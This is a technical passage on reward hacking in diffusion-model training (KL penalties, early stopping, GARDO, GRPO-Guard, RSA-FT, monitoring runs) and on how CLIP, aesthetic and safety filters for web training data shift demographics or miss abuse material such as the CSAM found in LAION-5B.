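A second method made the same edit without maximising the CLIP score. It adds noise to the picture and has the image generator predict how to remove it, once with a description of the original and once with a description of the desired result. It then uses the difference between the two predictions to change the picture. This produced clearly visible sunglasses but a CLIP score of only 0.271, so a program that ranked the two results by CLIP score would have kept the failed edit.

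This is a single example, but it affects how to read average scores. On 300 requests to edit faces, Zhou and colleagues' method reached an average CLIP score of 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the next best method. That average is almost the same as the score of the edit without sunglasses, so we can't tell from it how many of the 300 edits contained the requested change. The held-out scorers gave conflicting results. Of the seven methods compared, Zhou and colleagues' had the best ImageReward score but the second-lowest HPSv2 score. To find out how often the edits succeeded, someone would have to check each picture for the requested feature, by eye or with a detector not used in the optimisation.

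## Keeping the optimisation in check

Developers can limit reward hacking by repairing the scorer, as CrossPairs and ArtifactReward do, or by restricting the training that uses it. The more helpful approach depends on what causes the damage, and researchers disagree about that.

### Does every reward end in collapse?

Clark and colleagues, who developed DRaFT, blame the scorers, writing that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) blame the objective instead, arguing in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that maximising an average score destroys variety whichever scorer is used.

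Their proof is short. For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces image x. Its average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \;\le\; \max_x r(x)$$

A generator's average score can't exceed the highest score any image gets, and it reaches that maximum only if the generator produces only images with that score. If a single image has the highest score, the optimal generator returns only that image. This is true whether the reward is the aesthetic predictor or a perfect model of human taste.

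A generator trained only to maximise the score will return a single image for each prompt, with two exceptions. Several images may tie for the highest score, in which case any mixture of them is optimal, or the network may be unable to represent a generator that always returns the same picture. The second exception gives little protection in practice. Jena and colleagues used DRaFT to train SDXL on PickScore, and although they changed only the added LoRA matrices, the images for a prompt about an astronaut on a unicorn lost the original model's variation in pose and background.

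Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by randomly switching off parts of the scorer during training, in some runs more than 95% of it, but the images still collapsed. The same argument explains why, since averaging over the random choices just gives another scorer with its own highest-scoring image.

However, the proof shows only a loss of variety. With a perfect scorer, the one remaining image would be the best possible picture for the prompt, so average quality would rise. No score for single images can reward variety, because variety is a property of a set. The proof also describes only the end point of unlimited training. Both explanations are therefore partly right. Better scorers can prevent distorted or off-prompt images, but keeping variety requires a different objective or stopping training early.

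### What a KL penalty changes

The usual change to the objective is a KL penalty, measured from the generator's original distribution p_ref:

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The best p turns out to be the tilted distribution that steering methods aim for, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

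Solving this for r(x) and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals q, so q is the optimum. Every image the original generator could produce keeps some probability, and β controls how much the scores matter.

Suppose a generator can produce only three images for a prompt, and the third exploits a fault in the scorer. The table shows the optimal probability of each image, calculated from invented numbers.

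| Image | Score | Original | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.20 | 60% | 32% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Good | 0.25 | 39% | 57% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Exploit | 0.35 | 1% | 11% | 99.8% | 100% |

At β = 0.05, training helps because the good image becomes more common and the exploit stays fairly rare. Below about 0.027, the exploit becomes more common than the good image. Repairing the scorer so that it gives the exploit only 0.15 would fix the quality, but without a penalty the generator would then return the good image every time.

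At the optimum, only the exploit's original rarity limits how often it appears. If it had been as common as the good image from the start, as a slightly oversaturated picture might be, it would end up 7.4 times as common as the good image at β = 0.05.

Training programs cannot sum over all possible images, so they apply the penalty at each denoising step. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the directions that the trained and original networks predict, ‖v_θ − v_ref‖². The sum of such penalties over the steps gives an upper bound on the divergence between the two networks' finished images.

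A β that works for one generator may be useless for another. Jena and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 50 with DRaFT. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at 10, but SDXL still made high-quality images at 10. Each value required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

### Training with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues tested the penalty by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on three rewards. They set β to 0.04 for GenEval and spelling, and to 0.01 for PickScore. These values aren't comparable with those in the example above because Flow-GRPO weighs the penalty against normalised advantages instead of raw scores.

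The last three columns of the table come from DrawBench, a varied set of test prompts. DeQA, a scorer built on a multimodal language model, rates distortion and damaged texture.

| Training reward | Penalty | Result on that reward | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
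| Spelling | no | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Spelling | yes | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

When the reward was GenEval or spelling, training without the penalty damaged the images. The penalty prevented most of that damage and barely lowered the reward. With PickScore, the quality scores were nearly the same with and without the penalty, but without it the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The table doesn't show this collapse because each scorer rates one image at a time. The evidence for it is a set of example images.

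*AR-GRPO* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of variety when training LlamaGen, a generator that builds an image piece by piece, to make pictures of ImageNet categories. Recall, which estimates how much of the range of real photographs the generator covers, fell from 0.46 to 0.32 without a penalty and to 0.40 with one. The penalty prevented more than half of the loss.

It also slows training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

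Another drawback is that the penalty restrains all denoising steps, although the early steps mostly decide the composition and the later ones add detail. Jena and colleagues' alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, works after training. It mixes the predictions of the original and trained networks:

$$f(x_t) = \gamma(t)\,f_{\text{ref}}(x_t) + (1 - \gamma(t))\,f_\theta(x_t)$$

The weight γ falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end, so the original network sets the composition and the trained one finishes the picture. Participants in a 36-person study found these images more varied and of higher quality than those from DRaFT alone, and no worse at matching the prompt. The method suits changes of style, but if the original network draws three dogs when the prompt calls for four, the trained network may take over too late to correct the count.

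### Stopping early

The simplest restraint is to stop training before the images get worse. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the reward kept rising after the images had begun to deteriorate. They therefore used the checkpoint from step 100 to generate from categories and the one from step 300 to generate from prompts.

Early stopping needs no extra computation during training, but the generator misses whatever it would have learned later. Liu and colleagues' training curves show that a penalty has a different effect. The penalised generator learned more slowly than the unpenalised one but eventually reached about the same reward, with its image quality intact.

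Stopping early also works only if the builder notices the decline in time. Pref-GRPO reports that when FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPSv2, the scores from three other scorers rose along with the reward while the images became oversaturated.

### Several rewards at once

A developer can also train on a weighted sum of scores, so that an image has to score well with several scorers. Suppose a second scorer gives the three images in the earlier example 0.22, 0.26 and 0.10. The averages of the two scores are then 0.21, 0.255 and 0.225, so the exploit no longer scores highest.

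Yuan and colleagues combined three types of reward for LlamaGen. CLIP and HPSv2 scored how well each image matched the prompt, MANIQA scored its technical quality, and a small version of Qwen2.5-VL scored its realism. The team also trained versions with one type of reward left out.

| Rewards used in training | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | −1.78 | 0.153 |
| All three types | 32.4% | −0.71 | 0.208 |
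| Without prompt match | 22.5% | −0.81 | 0.203 |
| Without technical quality | 25.4% | −0.73 | 0.206 |
| Without realism | 26.0% | −0.68 | 0.209 |

Leaving out any one of the three reward types made the generator worse at GenEval than it had been before training, even though its ImageReward and HPSv2 scores rose sharply in every case. The version without the realism reward scored highest of all on both. These results support combining rewards, but using all three improved the GenEval score only slightly.

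Adding scorers doesn't help when they share a fault or when none of them measures the problem. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, adding an object detector to HPS left the colours oversaturated, because the detector doesn't measure colour.

### Coarser scores

Yuan and colleagues tried to reduce hacking of CLIP and HPSv2 by rounding their scores to three levels, worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the boundaries for CLIP were 0.25 and 0.30, raising an image's score from 0.26 to 0.29 would not change the reward, which would weaken the incentive for small increases. But raising it from 0.299 to 0.301 would add 0.5 to the reward, so the scorer's random errors would matter more near a boundary.

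The evidence for rounding the scores is weak. Yuan and colleagues added the rounded scores to the original ones instead of replacing them, so small increases in the original scores still raised the reward. They didn't test the rounding separately, and they still had to stop training early.

### Penalising only doubtful scores

A penalty on every image also holds back images that deserve their high scores. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, penalise only about 10% of the images, those whose scores look least trustworthy. To find them, the program calculates w, the share of the other images in the batch that an image beats, once for the training reward r and once for each of two other scorers:

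$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(r_1(x)\big) + w\big(r_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

The two other scorers are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the others, U is 0.70 and the program penalises it. An image that beats 95%, 80% and 90% on the same three scorers has a U of 0.10 and is not penalised.

GARDO also replaces the original generator in the penalty with a recent copy of the trained one whenever the two differ too much, or after a set number of steps. In addition, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours good images that differ from the rest. The distance comes from DINOv3, an image encoder that is not trained on captions in the way CLIP is.

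The table shows the results of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 95% | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image | 81% | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 95% | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, although the HPSv3 score still fell slightly. The rise in diversity is less convincing, because the measure uses the same DINOv3 distances that training rewarded. Without that reward, diversity was 20.0.

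The moving reference also weakens the protection. In the three-image example, training at β = 0.05 raises the exploit from 1% to 11%. If the program then makes this generator the new reference and trains again with the same β, the exploit rises to 54%, the same result as halving β. GARDO therefore depends on its other scorers catching exploits before each update of the reference.

In their main experiments, He and colleagues used an object detector and a text reader as rewards. If the reward is CLIP-based, like HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor may share its errors, and GARDO would then treat some exploits as trustworthy.

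He and colleagues also found a partial remedy that takes less compute: not dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. For generators trained on spelling without a penalty, this raised diversity from 18.2 to 19.4 and HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32, though the HPSv3 score was still well below the original model's 9.70.

### Making clipping work

Flow-GRPO has another safeguard, clipping. It should remove the incentive to raise ρ, the ratio of new to old probability, past a limit just above 1. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that ρ never reached this limit in the Flow-GRPO run it examined.

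The reason lies in how flow models calculate the ratio. For one denoising step,

$$\log\rho = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

Here Δμ is the old network's prediction for the step minus the new one's, ε is the random noise added in the step, and σ²Δt is the variance of that noise. The first term is never positive and the second averages to zero, so ratios tend to fall below 1, and images with positive advantages rarely reach the upper limit. The spread of the ratios also changes with σ, so the same limits are too loose at some steps and too tight at others.

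GRPO-Guard cancels the first term and removes σ√Δt from the second, which leaves −Δμ·ε. It also gives the steps more equal influence. In Flow-GRPO the largest gradients were about 20 times the smallest, and GRPO-Guard reduced that ratio to about 2.5.

Wang and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty. They measured quality as the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untrained model scored 1. After training on spelling, Flow-GRPO reached 94% text accuracy with a quality of 0.88, and GRPO-Guard reached 93% with a quality of 0.99. After training on GenEval, quality was 0.84 with Flow-GRPO and 0.89 with GRPO-Guard, so most of the damage remained even with GRPO-Guard. People who compared 100 pairs of images for each reward also preferred the images from GRPO-Guard.

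Clipping limits the size of each update but not how far the generator can move over many updates. It can delay the exploitation of a faulty scorer but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it can't correct the scorer.

### Flattening the reward

RSA-FT, the smoothing method in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replaces each image's score with the lowest score among very similar images:

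$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le d} r(x + \delta) \approx r\!\left(x - d\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

RSA-FT moves the image a small distance in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then uses the gradient at that point. Suppose one image scores 0.35 but drops to 0.22 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.30 and drops only to 0.28. The second image is better when the two are compared by their scores after the change. RSA-FT also makes a similar change to the generator's weights before calculating each update.

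In a DRaFT run with HPSv2 as the reward, steeper drops in score correlated with lower PickScores (−0.80) and lower ImageReward scores (−0.67). This is weak evidence that steepness causes bad images, because all these quantities change as training proceeds.

The results of training with the flattened reward are better evidence. AlignProp, a method similar to DRaFT, raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's HPSv2 score from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered its PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. Adding RSA-FT brought HPSv2 to 32.0 and PickScore to 21.53. The gains were much smaller for stronger methods and newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL's PickScore rose only from 22.37 to 22.41, which is about what the model scored before any training.

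Most of this evidence comes from scorers related to the one used in training, and the human study had only 17 raters. RSA-FT is also unlikely to correct a broad fault in the scorer. If a scorer overrates vivid colour, it overrates all the slightly different versions of a vivid image, so even the lowest of their scores is high.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

A scorer trained on more human choices should tolerate more optimisation before its errors dominate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in true quality:

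$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of human comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among possible outputs, and p is the fraction of outputs relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the limit stops rising. Further optimisation then brings little benefit and a growing risk of exploiting errors.

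The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. HPSv2's developers collected 5.8 times as many comparisons as ImageReward's. Other things being equal, this would justify increasing K by only log 5.8, or about 1.8. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1 when n is large, so this increase allows about 5.8 times as many candidates per prompt.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law on language models, not image generators. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained smaller scorers on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, both for best-of-n and for tilting the distribution towards high scores.

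For images, the law is a reason to increase the KL budget slowly as preference data grows, but it doesn't give a value for the budget, because nobody knows p for an image scorer. The penalties in image training also measure divergence along the whole denoising path, which can be much larger than the divergence between finished images.

### Monitoring a training run

Any of these restraints can fail, so a builder also needs a way to detect failure. The thresholds below are starting points, not established standards.

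1. Before training, choose about 200 prompts that cover styles, people, counts and positions, including some that don't ask for writing. Generate eight images for each with the original model, then repeat this with different starting noise. The differences between the two sets show how much each measure varies by chance.
2. At regular checkpoints, generate images for the same prompts and score them with models that don't share the reward's base. If the reward is CLIP, PickScore or HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor is a poor check because it also uses CLIP. Better choices include HPSv3, DeQA, an object detector and a text reader. Large vision-language models often contain a contrastive image encoder of their own, so it is worth finding out which one.
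3. Measure diversity separately for each prompt. For G images with DINOv3 embeddings e₁ to e_G, the average distance is

$$D = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

Developers can check whether the images are losing variety by comparing D with its value for the original model. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of the difference between two sets of images, is less suitable because it also rises when only the style changes. People can also compare 100 pairs of images from the current and previous checkpoints without knowing which is which. If they had no preference, the current checkpoint would win between 40 and 60 comparisons about 95% of the time. It also helps to show them all eight images for some of the prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore, their combined quality score rose 16% above the original model's, while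 the faces became nearly identical and the bodies distorted. A stopping rule, written before training begins, could end the run if an independent measure falls by more than its chance variation at two checkpoints in a row, if D falls by more than 10%, or if people clearly prefer the previous checkpoint. Developers would then return to the last checkpoint before the decline. The chosen checkpoint still needs testing on new prompts, with at least one measure that played no part in the choice, because picking the best of 20 checkpoints by a held-out score is itself a form of best-of-n and makes that score somewhat too high.

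## Filtering training data by score

Scorers also affect a generator before any reward training begins, because developers use them to choose which images it learns from. A program collects pictures and captions from the web, scores each pair, and discards those on the wrong side of a cut-off. The generator then trains on the rest. Filtering doesn't alter images to raise their scores, so it is affected only by the scorer's errors on images already on the web. But even a slight bias toward one kind of picture affects billions of images, and the generator can't easily learn what the filter has removed.

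### Three cut-offs

Training images usually come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers pair each image with its alt text, the description a website supplies for people who can't see the image. Many site owners write alt text to attract search engines or leave it uninformative, so developers discard most of the pairs. LAION-5B, for example, started with about 50 billion pairs and ended with 5.85 billion.

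| Filter | Score | Common cut-offs | Meant to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | CLIP cosine between image and caption | keep 0.28 or higher, or the top 30% | captions that don't describe the picture |
| Aesthetic | predicted rating from 1 to 10 | keep 5 or higher; 6.5 for small, selective sets | unattractive pictures |
| Unsafe content | estimated probability that the image is unsafe | drop above 0.95 or above 0.45 | sexual and other unsafe pictures |

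A similarity cut-off applies only to the encoder it was chosen for. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filtering methods, keeps the top 30% of pairs, which corresponds to a cosine cut-off of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. Switching encoders without adjusting the cut-off will change how much data is kept.

A filter changes the balance between two groups of images whenever they pass at different rates. If the groups start with N_A and N_B images and pass at rates p_A and p_B, the ratio afterwards is

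$$\frac{N'_A}{N'_B} = \frac{N_A}{N_B}\cdot\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

Stricter cut-offs usually increase the ratio of the higher-scoring group's pass rate to the lower-scoring group's. For example, both groups' scores might follow bell curves of the same width, with group A's average a fifth of a standard deviation higher. A cut-off that passes 31% of group A then passes 24% of group B, a ratio of 1.3. If the cut-off passes only 0.05% of group A, the ratio is 2.1.

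### Who passes the similarity filter

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited DataComp's similarity filter. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from the benchmark's unfiltered collection and compared pass rates across groups. Web data rarely records who is in a picture, so they estimated this by searching captions for identity words, using Amazon's Rekognition software to guess the gender and age of faces, and identifying each caption's language and each website's country.

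Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity words. Earlier audits had found the same pattern in filters that remove offensive text, but CLIP was never trained to detect offensive text.

About 11,000 images in a random sample contained exactly one detected face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after it. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points. The formula above gives A, the male-labelled group, an advantage of 1.639/1.421, or 1.15. Together with the 3.8-point difference, this implies that about 29% of the male-labelled images passed and 25% of the female-labelled ones. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the group that starts with fewer images also loses a larger share of them. The direction reversed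 among faces that looked younger than 20, where female-labelled images were more numerous and passed more often.

The researchers also compared CLIP's embeddings of these faces with its embeddings of portraits whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. This gave similar results for gender, with pass rates of 28% and 25%. The results for race don't fit simple amplification. Images that CLIP placed closest to white faces made up two thirds of the sample, but those closest to Black faces passed most often. Those closest to Asian faces passed least often.

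Language has a larger effect. English captions made up 35.5% of the unfiltered sample, and 48% of them passed, compared with 30% of all pairs. Filtering would therefore raise their share to about 57%. The cause is almost certainly CLIP's training on English captions. Websites from non-Western countries also had low pass rates, but the gap was smaller and sometimes absent among English captions alone, so language probably explains much of it.

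The filter passed 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women", about twice the overall rate. Nearly all of these captions are in English, so the 48% pass rate for English captions is the fairer comparison. The filter also favoured some stereotyped combinations. Captions with "girl" or "queen" passed more often when they also contained words for women, as did captions with "technology", "career" or "person" when they also contained words for men.

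Stock-photo websites had the highest pass rate, 20 points above the next category. Their business depends on accurate captions, so the filter is working as its designers intended. But it also shifts the training set towards commercial pictures.

The audit doesn't show that CLIP itself is biased against a group. Images of older women might pass the filter less often because the websites that show them have poorer alt text. The training set loses the images either way, but new captions would fix poor alt text, while a bias in CLIP would require another encoder or different cut-offs.

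### Harmful material that passes

DataComp's developers had already removed text and images that their classifiers flagged as unsafe. Hong and colleagues looked up the website category of about 400,000 of the remaining image-text pairs. Of these, 4,104 came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare lists under pornography, violence or similar categories, and 1,038 of those also passed the similarity filter. They read the 4,104 captions and found 211 that were sexually explicit, 11 of which had passed the filter.

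Scaling these results up to DataComp's full collection of 12.8 billion pairs gives an estimate of about 6.8 million explicit captions before similarity filtering and 350,000 after it. The second number is very rough because it is based on only 11 examples. Both are probably too low, since the researchers checked only English captions from listed websites and did not look at the pictures. The similarity filter removed most of the explicit captions, but it can't do so reliably, because an explicit caption can accurately describe its picture.

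### What the aesthetic filter keeps

Taylor and colleagues audited the LAION aesthetic predictor on the dataset LAION built with it, about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. They compared the whole set with the roughly 625,000 images that score 6.5 or higher, which researchers often use to fine-tune generators. Only about one image in 2,000 reaches this cut-off, so small differences in average score can have large effects on which images pass.

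For each identity word w, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and passing the cut-off:

$$\text{PMI}(w) = \log\frac{P(\text{passes}\mid w)}{P(\text{passes})}$$

A PMI of zero means captions with the word pass at the average rate. "Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity words tested. Captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to fall below the cut-off. Captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often than average, while those that mention Jews or Muslims passed less often.

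The 6.5 subset has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", but only 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender", 2 with "bisexual" and none with "non-binary". A generator fine-tuned on this subset would have almost no images captioned with the last four terms.

These results are compatible with the DataComp audit, in which images of women's faces passed the filter less often. That audit tested a different filter and counted faces, whereas Taylor and colleagues counted words in captions. Words for Asian and African people had a higher PMI than "European" or "Caucasian". This is weak evidence that the predictor gives higher scores to images of Asian and African people, because captions leave out what their writers take for granted, and few people write "Caucasian" in the caption of an ordinary photograph.

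Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. The table shows eight of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | 6 or higher | 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
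| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

No African, Islamic or Egyptian work scored 6.5 or higher. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western and Japanese art, but they note that the predictor also favours flat pictures over objects. The table supports the second explanation at least as well. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median, and only one of the 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects passed. Of the 177 images that passed, 72 were oil paintings, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints and 26 were watercolours. Separating the effect of culture from that of medium would require comparing works in the same medium, such as Persian and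 European paintings.

Someone building a dataset loses the same images under either explanation, and a cut-off lower than 6.5 can still remove many of them. The median score is below 5 in 15 of the 19 departments, so the common cut-off of 5 would remove more than half of the images from each of those 15.

Among 81,444 works from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt, the predictor strongly favored realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits. It gave scores of 6.5 or higher to 376 of the 384 works by Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city scenes. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high.

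These preferences are unsurprising given where the predictor's ratings came from. Most of its training images are contest photographs from 2002 to 2012. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings of AI-generated pictures, and according to that dataset's documentation, its raters were mostly Western AI enthusiasts whose taste leans towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

Averaging the votes also hides disagreement. If half the voters give an unusual photograph a 9 and half give it a 3, the predictor learns to give it a 6, the same as a photograph that everyone finds fairly good. The researchers who collected the contest votes found that the photographs people disagreed about most were often unconventional, so they published the full distribution of votes.

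### How removing sexual images removed women

Filtering out unsafe images can also change who appears in the training data. OpenAI discovered this in 2022 while preparing DALL·E 2. Its engineers trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images and set strict cut-offs, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break any rules.

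To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of its earlier generator GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that this was because women appear in sexualised pictures on the web more often than men do, and because the classifiers may have been biased. Such counts are a limited check, since the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%, which seems too little to explain the change for "a ceo". The filters may have removed women from some kinds of picture much more than from others, or the generator may have exaggerated the difference.

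The fix was to give more weight in training to the kinds of images the filter had made rarer. In OpenAI's example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining photographs show cats. Counting each dog photograph twice restores the balance.

To do this without listing every category, OpenAI trained a small classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It saw equal numbers from each. The weight of an image x is then

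$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered data, images like it are four times as common there as in the filtered data, so the image gets a weight of 4. In the cats-and-dogs example, the weights are 0.75 for cats and 1.5 for dogs.

The classifier must not be too accurate, because if it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give every surviving image the same weight. Filtering increases each surviving image's share of the data by the same factor. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear model on embeddings from a small CLIP model. This classifier could recognise broad kinds of picture but not predict the filter's decision on each one.

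After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values, and the generator behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the problem prompts. But reweighting can only undo the filter's effect. It doesn't correct the imbalance in the original data, and it can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed entirely.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the developers loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst categories, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This left more training data and removed fewer pictures of women. The card gives no before-and-after figures, so it's unclear how much of the bias the change prevented.

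### Abuse material in LAION-5B

Filters can also miss harmful material, which can be far more serious than removing acceptable material. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on parts of this dataset. LAION responded that it had developed and applied its own filters against illegal content before releasing its datasets.

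Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, relied mainly on hashes, short codes computed from an image file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or compressed copies. Matching doesn't require anyone to look at the images, and the observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers did not view them. Thiel also searched for images with embeddings close to those of known material and found new cases, which outside organisations verified.

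LAION withdrew the dataset and compared it with a list from Thiel and 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Thiel's report had identified.

Most of the matches had an unsafe-content score above 0.95, so the classifier had detected most of the known material, but LAION had only tagged such images and had left many of them in the dataset. At least 92 images scored below 0.95, and a cut-off at that level would have missed them. Thiel examined only a subset of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), so the classifier may have missed more.

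The number of abuse images is disputed. SiliconANGLE expected thousands more in the unexamined files. LAION rejects estimates of many thousands and calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links are probably dead. But that bound covers only images on the hash lists, and neither side can count images that no organisation has yet identified.

LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough and recommended hash lists to everyone who builds datasets from the web. It then released two cleaned versions, both without the matched links. The first also drops images that score above 0.95 and have suspicious words in their captions. This removed 65 million images, or about 29,000 for every known match. The second drops everything above 0.45, which brought the total removed to 176 million images, or 3% of the dataset. Losses this large are hard to avoid when the material is so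 rare, and they make it more important to check who appears in the discarded images.

### Filtering in 2026

Recent datasets combine several safeguards. For *MONET*, Aubin and colleagues first removed 1.29 million LAION images that were not in the stricter of the two cleaned versions. They then ran two public detectors and one of their own, and removed another 1.19 million images that at least one detector flagged.

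Suppose that each of three detectors misses 10% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.1% but wrongly flag 5.9%. If they all miss the same images, they still miss 10%. The benefit therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, which Aubin and colleagues don't report. As a final check, they inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of unsafe images and found no more unsafe images. This suggests that few unsafe images resembling those examples remain, but it is little evidence about other kinds.

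Filters that don't rely on a score also address the preference for stock photographs. A website blocklist, intended mostly to exclude stock-photo providers, removed 2.42 million images, and watermark detectors removed another 3.36 million.

The safety filters for *MONET* removed only about 2% of the pool. Earlier cut-offs for resolution and aesthetic score had already removed 97% of the images from the two largest sources, reducing them from about 2.85 billion to 91 million. Those cut-offs therefore had far more influence than the safety filters on what a generator trained on *MONET* learns.

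Aubin and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate who appears in about 5 million of the final images. European and North American settings dominate, and very light and very dark skin tones are underrepresented, while gender is roughly balanced. They attribute these biases largely to the original sources. But they don't report the same audit for the images before filtering, so we can't tell from their figures how much the aesthetic cut-off contributed.

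Some developers have replaced the LAION predictor. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (ERNIE Team, Baidu, 2026) compares four aesthetic models on 1,000 images ranked by people trained in art, design or photography. The images include snapshots, posters and anime as well as professional photographs. The table gives each model's rank correlation with the human rankings.

| Aesthetic model | Rank correlation |
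|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.29 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.43 |
| UniPercept | 0.45 |
| ERNIE-Image-Aes | 0.74 |

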